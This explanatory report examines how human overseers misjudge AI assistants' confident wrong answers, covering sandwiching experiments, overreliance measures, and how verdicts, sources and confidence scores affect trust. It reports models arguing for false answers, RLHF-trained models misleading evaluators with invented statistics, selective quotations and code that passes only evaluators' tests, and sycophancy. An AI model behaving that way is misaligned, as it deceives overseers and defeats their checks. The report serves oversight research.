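# Calibrating overseer trust in AI assistants that give confident but wrong answers

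## What Bowman et al. observed and how to measure misplaced trust

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge the systems' outputs, both to train the systems and to decide whether they are fit for use. These overseers often face questions they could not answer alone, in fields such as law or medicine, so they ask an AI assistant for help. Often the assistant is the system they are reviewing. Calibrating an overseer's trust means matching their confidence in the assistant's answers to how often those answers are right. Overseers can err by accepting a false answer because it sounds sure and plausible, or by rejecting a good one.

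*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which reports an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, includes a transcript that shows misplaced trust. A participant had to answer an exam question about which form of leadership got the most work out of people in a 1939 psychology experiment. The options were laissez-faire, democratic, authoritarian, and a mix of laissez-faire and democratic. The participant asked the assistant about the study in general, then asked whether statements based on two of the options were true or false. As the instructions recommended, the participant started a new conversation each time so that earlier replies could not influence later ones. The assistant rejected laissez-faire leadership and said the democratic group was the most productive. In the next conversation, it rejected authoritarian leadership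 and credited a "participative" style, and the participant chose "democratic".

In both replies, leaders who involve the group get the most work out of it, but almost everything else differed. One reply put authoritarian leadership in the middle and laissez-faire leadership last, while the other put authoritarian leadership last. At least one account was false, and the participant could see both. Bowman and colleagues present the exchange as an example of people accepting confident false claims because they know little about the subject and have few ways to check. However, the answer line under the printed transcript marks "democratic" as correct, so either that line is a misprint or the participant reached the right option on bad evidence.

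### The experiment

The wider problem is scalable oversight, or how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors on the task at hand. In 2022 no system outperformed people broadly enough for anyone to study this directly, so Bowman and colleagues took up an untested proposal from the year before, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then use the model to do the task as reliably as they can, without help from the experts or their writings. The experts only score the result at the end. The researchers hope to find a method that works so dependably at the first attempt that the experts become unnecessary. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still keeps the same roles and measures how close supervision by non-experts comes to supervision by experts.

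Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used answer keys in place of the experts. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Participants could chat with it but not retrain it. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests. MMLU collects questions from school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about texts of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes, so they depended on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

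Five people worked on each test. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, and rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. The published results cover four of the five people.

| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
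| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| Group vote with the assistant | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |

People using the assistant beat the model's best result by about ten points on both tests, and beat their own unaided scores by more. They still scored below experts, whom published estimates put at 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY.

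Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often answers given with that confidence are right. To compute calibration error, Bowman and colleagues sorted the answers into five bins by confidence, took the absolute gap in each bin between stated confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the five gaps. For example, a bin with 42% stated confidence and 39% right answers has a gap of 3 percentage points.

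On MMLU, the assistant raised participants' mean confidence from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Participants went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident, and calibration error doubled. On QuALITY, confidence rose more, from 38% to 75%, but accuracy rose with it and calibration error fell from 17 to 7. A rise in confidence therefore doesn't prove that trust is misplaced. Calibration error alone can't show this either, because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

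The group votes are more worrying. Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers, weighting each by its confidence. On MMLU, 84 of the combined answers carried the maximum confidence of 99%, and 81% of those were right. On QuALITY, 89 carried the maximum, and 88% were right. About 16 of the vote's 22 wrong answers on MMLU, and about 11 of its 14 on QuALITY, therefore carried 99% confidence. An organisation that accepted the most confident answers and sent the rest to experts would have missed most of the errors. Part of the fault lies in the voting rule, which multiplies the participants' probabilities as though they had reached their views independently, when all four had consulted the same assistant.

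Bowman and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked, whereas overseers in real use have to judge their method without that feedback. The feedback probably had little direct effect on scores, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. The effect of excluding two participants is harder to assess. One person on each test had scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and had beaten the model's best result. Leaving them out made sense because sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model, but it hides cases in which assistance fails to help. Bowman and colleagues concluded that their results were too weak to justify using the method where the stakes are high.

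### What the transcripts suggest

Participants reported asking the assistant for individual facts before asking for help with the whole question, testing each option as a true-or-false statement in a fresh conversation, and having the assistant explain its reasoning step by step. Bowman and colleagues suggested that such cross-examination contributed to the gains.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and came to doubt this for MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on those they got wrong. Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a right answer, and people who reset the conversation at least once did worse than those who never did. Accuracy was highest when participants did not consult the assistant at all. In the extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues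 (2025) found a wider gap in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model, with an average of 3.61 messages for right answers and 5.80 for wrong ones.

Long conversations may not have caused the errors, because people ask more about questions they find hard and also get those questions wrong more often. This fits with Recchia and colleagues' suggestion that some of the improvement came from participants answering what they already knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest.

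A rough calculation gives the score that strategy could produce. Suppose participants either knew an MMLU answer or guessed among the four options. Their unaided score of 57.2% then implies they knew about 43% of the answers. If they kept those and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest, and the assistant was right on 57.2% of the rest, as it was overall, they would score about 76%. They actually scored 75.4%. The assumptions are crude, since the assistant may well have done worse on the questions people found hard, and the close match may be luck. But participants would not need any skill in spotting the assistant's mistakes to gain this much.

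The strategy also helps less as the assistant becomes more accurate. Under the same assumptions, an overseer who knows a share *k* of the answers adds *k*(1 − *a*) to the score of an assistant with accuracy *a*. With *k* at 43%, the overseer adds 18 points when the assistant is right 57% of the time and 2 points when it is right 95% of the time. Once the assistant knows everything the overseer knows, the overseer adds nothing, because all the remaining errors are on questions where the overseer defers, so none are caught. The overseer is then approving answers without checking them, although the combined score may be higher than ever.

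QuALITY showed no such pattern. Participants sent an average of 4.53 messages on questions they got right and 4.54 on those they got wrong, and the replication found no significant difference either. Recchia and colleagues point out that participants could not have known the answers in advance, because the questions were about texts they had no time to read. But they had the text in front of them, so they asked the assistant for quotations and searched for them, or searched for a distinctive word from its paraphrase. This makes the QuALITY gain better evidence of checking than the MMLU gain, and it may be why participants' confidence was closer to their accuracy on QuALITY.

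### Scoring overseers

Total accuracy can rise because people check the AI's answers or because they defer to them, so a rise alone does not show that oversight works, though accuracy is still the usual measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Others counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, which does not show whether they should have. Trust questionnaires do not show this either, because people may report great trust in a system without being able to tell its good advice from its bad. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, accordingly treat overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling or attitude.

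An evaluator needs two scores for each overseer: accuracy on the questions the assistant gets right, and accuracy on those it gets wrong. Both need to be compared with unassisted scores, either from a separate group or from the same people before they see the assistant's answer. Overreliance is accepting the assistant's wrong answers. If there is a separate unassisted group, overreliance shows up as a lower score than that group's on the questions the assistant gets wrong. Underreliance is rejecting the assistant's right answers. The evaluator should also compare each overseer's overall accuracy with the deference baseline, which is the score an overseer would get by always accepting the assistant's answer.

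The following numbers are invented. An assistant answers 100 questions and gets 75 right.

| | Right on the 75 the assistant gets right | Right on the 25 it gets wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted overseers | 40 (53%) | 13 (52%) | 53% |
| Assisted overseers | 65 (87%) | 10 (40%) | 75% |
| Always accepting the assistant | 75 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 75% |

With the assistant's help, the overseers' overall accuracy rose by 22 points, but only to the level they would have reached by accepting every answer it gave. They corrected ten of the assistant's errors and changed ten of its right answers to wrong ones. On the questions the assistant got wrong, its help lowered their accuracy from 52% to 40%. An organisation that cares only about overall accuracy could save the cost of the overseers. One that cares mainly about catching errors might keep them, since ten caught errors may be worth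 more than ten false alarms, but it should ask why they caught more errors without help.

Overseers do better than accepting every answer only when they correct more of the assistant's errors than they reject of its right answers. This becomes harder as the assistant improves. If the assistant is 75% accurate, an overseer who corrects 40% of its errors can reject up to 13% of its right answers before doing worse than accepting everything. If it is 95% accurate, the limit for the same overseer is only 2%. The pattern in the example is plausible. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that one form of assistance left total accuracy almost unchanged while accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

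The split is hard to measure because good assistants make few errors. In the invented example, the fall from 52% to 40% is a difference of three questions out of 25. A score of 40% on 25 questions has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so a real trial of this size could not distinguish such a fall from chance. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, collecting even 25 errors takes 500 questions. Researchers can plant extra errors, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest for controlled studies, but that changes the situation under test. If the assistant argues for the wrong answer half the time, as in some earlier experiments, a person who always defers to it scores only 50%, which is easy to beat. Recchia and colleagues object that such a set-up cannot show how people behave towards an assistant they know to be usually right.

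Most experiments ask people for their own answer before showing them the assistant's; 20 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review did so. This lets researchers see who changed their mind. In the invented example, the drop from 13 to 10 is a net figure, and could mean that the assistant turned five right answers wrong and two wrong answers right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes the cases. Overseers who start out right and get wrong advice either keep their answer or change it, as do those who start out wrong and get right advice. When overseer and assistant agree from the start, the outcome doesn't show whether the overseer relied on the assistant. But a mistake they share still gets through, so the simple split, which counts it, should remain the main score for oversight.

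Measuring both undertrust and overtrust shows which is the larger problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct suggestion, but gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. A general warning to distrust the AI would have addressed the smaller problem.

A chat assistant may give one answer when asked directly and another ten messages later, so it is not always clear which answer to score against. In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 cases in which participants were right although the assistant had been wrong when asked beforehand. In 20 of them, the assistant had supported the right answer during the chat. Evaluators who use only the earlier answer will credit overseers with corrections they never made, so they should also record what the assistant told each person.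 Ibrahim and colleagues add that many tasks have no single right answer or moment of decision, and that a user may adopt half of a reply, or accept its framing but reject its conclusion. For such tasks the two scores are at best a rough guide, and evaluators have to look at how the task turned out and whether the overseer checked anything along the way.

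## Why overseers accept wrong answers

An overseer's score on the questions the assistant gets wrong shows how often the assistant misled them, but not why. Overseers accept wrong answers partly because of how people treat advice from a machine, which an organisation can influence by changing what its overseers see, learn and have to do. The other cause is the advice itself. Developers train assistants to give answers that people approve of, and people approve of some wrong answers. Preparing overseers better does not remove the pressure towards such answers, which comes from the assistant's training.

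### How people treat advice from machines

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to neglect evidence against it. Researchers first studied it in pilots with automated cockpit aids, and later in clinicians with software that suggests diagnoses. People missed problems that the machine failed to flag and followed recommendations that other evidence contradicted. Those systems mostly gave short alerts or recommendations, whereas a chat assistant can also argue for its answer and reply to objections.

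*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a confident AI assistant that keeps giving wrong answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. Each then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered again. The researchers assigned the model an answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Depending on the participant, it argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, so the share of participants who switched to its answer shows how much they trusted it by then.

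In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a false answer.

| Fifth question | Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | Gave in to an adviser right on all four earlier questions | Gave in to one right on two | Gave in to one right on none |
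|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant confident and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Participants could tell reliable advisers from unreliable ones only when they saw the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. Feedback did not solve the problem. In the first experiment, 61% of participants switched to the answer of an adviser they had just seen fail four times, when about 40% would have switched by chance.

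Participants' trust in the adviser was high at the outset and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. A fourth experiment compared a model with human advisers. When participants disagreed with their adviser on the first question, they switched to the model's answer 83% of the time and to the human adviser's answer 50% of the time.

People did resist some false claims. In the third experiment, participants without feedback who disagreed with the model on one of the first four questions gave in 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet resisting a false claim did not make them warier of the adviser. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones to people who were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point more persuasive to people who were 50% confident. Overseers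 mostly consult an assistant about things they are unsure of, so they would find false claims almost as persuasive as true ones.

Ordinary assistants are not instructed to win arguments, so these rates of persuasion are probably higher than in normal use. The finding about feedback depends less on this instruction, because it compares people who faced the same kind of adviser. It is also relevant to the results of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had such feedback.

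An overseer who cannot judge an answer can still help by saying so, because someone else can then take the question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that AI advice almost stops people from admitting that they don't know. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be explained as sensible use of a reliable tool. Participants could decline any question. When no money was at stake, they declined 17% to 44% of questions without AI, depending on the experiment, and 1% to 6% with it.

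They also got fewer questions right, 9.2% with AI against 27.5% without. Since they attempted more questions and still got fewer right, the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right by themselves. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The pattern held when the advice appeared without participants asking for it. By contrast, people who get advice from another person typically move only about a third of the way towards that person's view, as Marcoccia and colleagues note.

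Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and saw no change in pay when they declined to answer. In the experiment that repeated this rule before every question, payment cut requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of a possible six and raised accuracy with AI from 11% to 16%. But paid participants with AI still declined only 8% of the questions, against 41% for paid participants without it. At these rates, paid participants without AI roughly broke even, while those with AI lost about six cents a question. Larger stakes might do more. It is also unknown whether AI reduces "I don't know" answers as much when it is usually right.

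Overreliance can show in how people work with an assistant. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip with an assistant's help. The researchers planted plausible errors in the assistant's replies and measured how much these affected the finished work. On the trip-planning task, overreliant participants typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and edited little. Those who let through few errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted. On the two writing tasks, none of the overreliant participants spent time reading the task before doing anything else. When ranking equipment, they went back to the assistant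 for each item, whereas others read its reply and then finished the ranking alone. A small group paused for a long time before writing to the assistant, apparently in doubt, but then accepted its answers.

Such signs could help an organisation spot overreliance without knowing which answers are wrong. But they are only correlations from a study whose participants had little time and risked losing pay if they did not use the assistant. Fast copying may result from hurry or boredom, so banning it might not make anyone check more.

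In all three studies the researchers arranged for the errors, and the participants were students or paid online volunteers, not trained overseers. Professionals might do better because they know more, or worse because an assistant that is nearly always right gives them less reason to check its answers.

### How training can reward a persuasive error

Liu and colleagues instructed their assistant to defend its planted errors when anyone questioned them. Commercial assistants have no such instruction, but training on human approval can push them to do the same. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Truth affects the score only to the extent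 that raters recognise it. If they cannot tell which answer is right and the wrong one sounds better, the wrong one gets the higher reward.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this changes the frequency of any given trait. In the idealised case, the trained assistant gives an answer with a probability proportional to

*p* × e^(*βr*)

where *p* is the answer's probability before training, *r* is its reward, and *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. A trait becomes more common if the answers that have it receive, on average, a larger weight e^(*βr*) than the answers that lack it.

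A hypothetical example shows how training can amplify a mild preference. Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's mistaken belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction in 60% of comparisons. The usual reward model turns that preference into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. With *β* at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, and the assistant agrees 27% of the time. With *β* at 5, it multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the assistant agrees 65% of the time. If the assistant never agreed with mistaken users before training, the rate would stay at zero. The same formula applies to a confident tone, an invented quotation or anything else that raters tend to reward.

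Sycophancy is agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, and researchers have documented it for longer than the other traits. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that language models repeat back a user's stated views, and Bowman and colleagues noticed that their assistant went along with participants' mistakes. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a sycophantic answer to a correct one.

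More recent measurements show that the incentive to agree with users persists on some questions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but agreeing replies scored higher for roughly 30–40%. When the researchers then generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. These figures don't show how often today's commercial assistants agree with users' mistakes.

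The incentive has also affected a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model for many users, because it was too sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check.

An AI assistant can flatter people less without misleading them less. In Jones and colleagues' transcripts, GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions. But when defending a false answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. The figures for misleading statements are less reliable because the people who coded the transcripts often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

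### Whether RLHF makes models harder to judge

A trick that works on a reward model may be obvious to a person. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) therefore measured how well people could judge the output of two small models before and after RLHF. One model chose between two answers to each QuALITY question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a collection of coding problems. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the text in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

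After RLHF, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluators accepted (the false positive rate) rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming. A second QuALITY experiment, with a reward model trained on general chat preferences, produced a similar rise. The models' accuracy hardly improved. The evaluators did not rush. They used their full three minutes on QuALITY and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on the earlier ones.

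The evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Before RLHF, the QuALITY model's arguments sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. For programming, the researchers had rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators tended to write simple tests too. The model learned to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed harder ones. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set but failed at least one of the evaluator's tests.

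This evidence has a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the QuALITY stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The reward model did not see the stories at all. The assistant could therefore learn to sound right even though it had little chance of learning to be right. Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer went up while accuracy went down. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern still did not return, so it must also have depended on the older model or its prompting. The training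 had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but nobody has re-run that experiment.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design, since real evaluators also work with limited information, but their paper had not mentioned these limits. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The evaluators' errors were real and show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, but they are poor evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect. The flawed training resembles a case that matters for scalable oversight, in which the grader cannot check the answers. But in that case the assistant may know the right answer, whereas the QuALITY model usually had no way to find it.

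### Sycophancy and confident error

Bo and colleagues studied how a chatbot's sycophancy affects its user. Twenty-four undergraduates each debugged two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot instructed to support their beliefs and the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them. The students shared mistaken ideas with both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar extent. With the sycophantic chatbot, however, they spent 47.4% of their time overrelying on it, such as by applying irrelevant fixes, compared with 3% with the other. They achieved about 5% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the sycophantic chatbot and 49% with the other.

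Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five attributed the difference to features such as formatting or depth of explanation. Their ratings of the chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly, and some blamed their own questions for the poor results. An overseer's satisfaction with an assistant is therefore a bad guide to whether it corrects their mistakes. One student dismissed an accurate correction and then rated the chatbot that gave it as unreliable. Training an assistant on ratings like this would teach it to agree. The researchers wrote the sycophancy into the chatbot's instructions and encouraged students to state their own theories, so little can be inferred about off-the-shelf assistants from the size of the effect.

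A sycophantic assistant echoes the user's view, but an assistant can also be confidently wrong without doing so. Marcoccia and colleagues' model gave false answers about films with no hint of what the participant believed, and Jones and colleagues' advisers openly contradicted people. The Axios article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study of management consultants who challenged a model's mistakes. The more they objected, the more the model tried to persuade them, sometimes with flattery.

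Evaluators can tell sycophancy from ordinary error by asking a question neutrally, then asking it again in a new conversation with a mistaken opinion added. If the assistant is right the first time and adopts the mistake the second time, the opinion probably swayed it, but if it is wrong both times, the opinion is not the cause. Overseers can reduce sycophancy by keeping their own view out of the question, and evaluators who collect people's answers beforehand should keep those answers from the assistant. Neutral wording does not prevent confident errors that have other causes, so overseers need another way to tell which answers to doubt.

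## Choosing what the assistant shows the overseer

An assistant can show its overseer a verdict, an explanation, a confidence score, its sources, or a warning that it may be wrong. Any of these might help the overseer decide which answers to doubt, but some also make wrong answers more convincing.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared most of these options on one task. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. All could search the web, and most also saw the output of an AI fact-checker. This program split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers scored everyone against the majority view of three trained fact-checkers.

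The comparison covered the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence. Ten separate groups of online workers, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the fact-checker's output or none of it.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
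| The same plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The AI's verdict was right for 60.5% of these sentences, so that is the deference baseline.

### Verdicts and explanations

A verdict saves the overseer work, and an explanation is supposed to let them check the reasoning behind it. In Jain and colleagues' trial, raters who saw both did very well where the AI was right but significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the harm didn't show in overall accuracy. With a confidence score added, raters scored 84% where the AI was right but still did significantly worse where it was wrong. A verdict with only a confidence score also did harm, while the drop from a verdict alone was small enough to be chance.

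Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Among raters offered this bonus, those who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on cases the AI got wrong than those who had no help.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with factual questions. They gave 308 people eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them a language model's answers, which were right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

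| Shown with the answer | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after an answer without an explanation, but only 28% did after an answer with one. Participants' accuracy was low in every condition when the AI was wrong, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

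Some models also produce a reasoning trace, the working they write out before answering. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Those who saw the full trace accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% for those who saw only the answer, but they were no better at rejecting wrong ones. With an explanation that gave arguments for and against the answer, acceptance of wrong answers fell from about 53% to 47%, but with 25 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Total accuracy was 60.4% with both the trace and the two-sided explanation.

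An explanation can expose a mistake by contradicting itself. In Kim and colleagues' study, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. Training can also remove such contradictions without correcting the answers, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

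Verdicts and explanations suit work in which the assistant is much more accurate than its overseers and an occasional missed error does little harm. If the overseers' job is to catch errors, the designer should consider leaving out the verdicts and explanations. If these have to stay, a sign of trouble is that overseers become more accurate at judging the assistant's right answers but less accurate at judging its wrong ones.

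### Sources and quoted evidence

In Jain and colleagues' trial, search results with selected quotations were the only display that improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Accuracy on the AI's wrong verdicts rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, but the rise was not significant. Search results without the selected quotations did not change accuracy, although raters spent longer on them than on any other display. The benefit therefore seems to come from having the AI find the relevant passages and leaving the conclusion to the rater.

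The quotations may have done no harm because an AI can find sound evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. But software had checked that each quotation appeared in the search results, and an assistant that invents or distorts quotations could do more damage. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations built around extracts from the evidence did not increase overreliance on wrong fact-checks, compared with no explanation. It also warns that someone could mislead people by picking quotations selectively, as Wen and colleagues' model learned to do.

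Links are less effective than quotations because people have to open them. In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the people who chose to open sources and those who didn't. Even those who opened sources usually answered incorrectly, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Providing sources also raised people's confidence in their answers when the AI was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Designers should therefore show the key passage on the screen and record how often overseers open the linked sources.

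Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the assistant is and how much harm its errors do. In Kim and colleagues' results, the explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better assistant, the explanation would raise total accuracy whenever the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time, but people would also accept more of its errors.

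### Confidence scores

Confidence scores are meant to help overseers decide which answers to check. They can do this only if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones, which calibration alone does not guarantee. An assistant that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the overseer find the 20% that are wrong. Confident errors have high scores, so an overseer who relies on the scores is less likely to check those answers.

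Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that advice helped people much more when its confidence labels matched whether it was right. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, then offered advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and let them change their answers. The advice was right half the time. On eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low, and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice. On seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People tended to accept wrong advice labelled high confidence and reject right advice labelled low confidence.

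The good labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated, never marked a wrong answer as high confidence. A calibrated assistant still makes some mistakes at high confidence, so a real confidence score would probably help less than these labels did. The two sets of puzzles were also different, so some of the gap in results may come from their difficulty.

People can learn to correct for a score that is too high or too low. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, 200 participants had to judge whether an AI was right from its confidence score alone, and learned after each of 50 trials whether they had judged correctly. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. Li and Steyvers describe this learning with the equation

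log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*))

where *c* is the displayed confidence, *v* is the chance that the person gives the AI of being right, *b* is their general trust in it, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its score. After each trial, people adjust *b* and *w* according to how far off they were. They began by treating a displayed 50% as about 65%. By the end, those with the overconfident AI treated it as about 13%.

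A fourth group used an AI whose scores tended to be high when its answers were wrong. Their accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them did not learn to use the score.

These results depend on two conditions that overseers often lack. First, participants got immediate feedback. In Jones and colleagues' study, people without it could not tell good advisers from bad ones. Second, the researchers had generated scores that separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, so participants only had to learn which cutoff to use. If wrong answers get the same scores as right ones, practice cannot help people find a cutoff that separates them.

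Language models' stated confidence may not separate right answers from wrong ones well. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports how confident models were in each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The four figures should add up to 100%. When the models treated each option as their own answer, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When the option came from the user, the total was between 135% and 243%. A model may thus report high confidence in an answer largely because the answer is its own.

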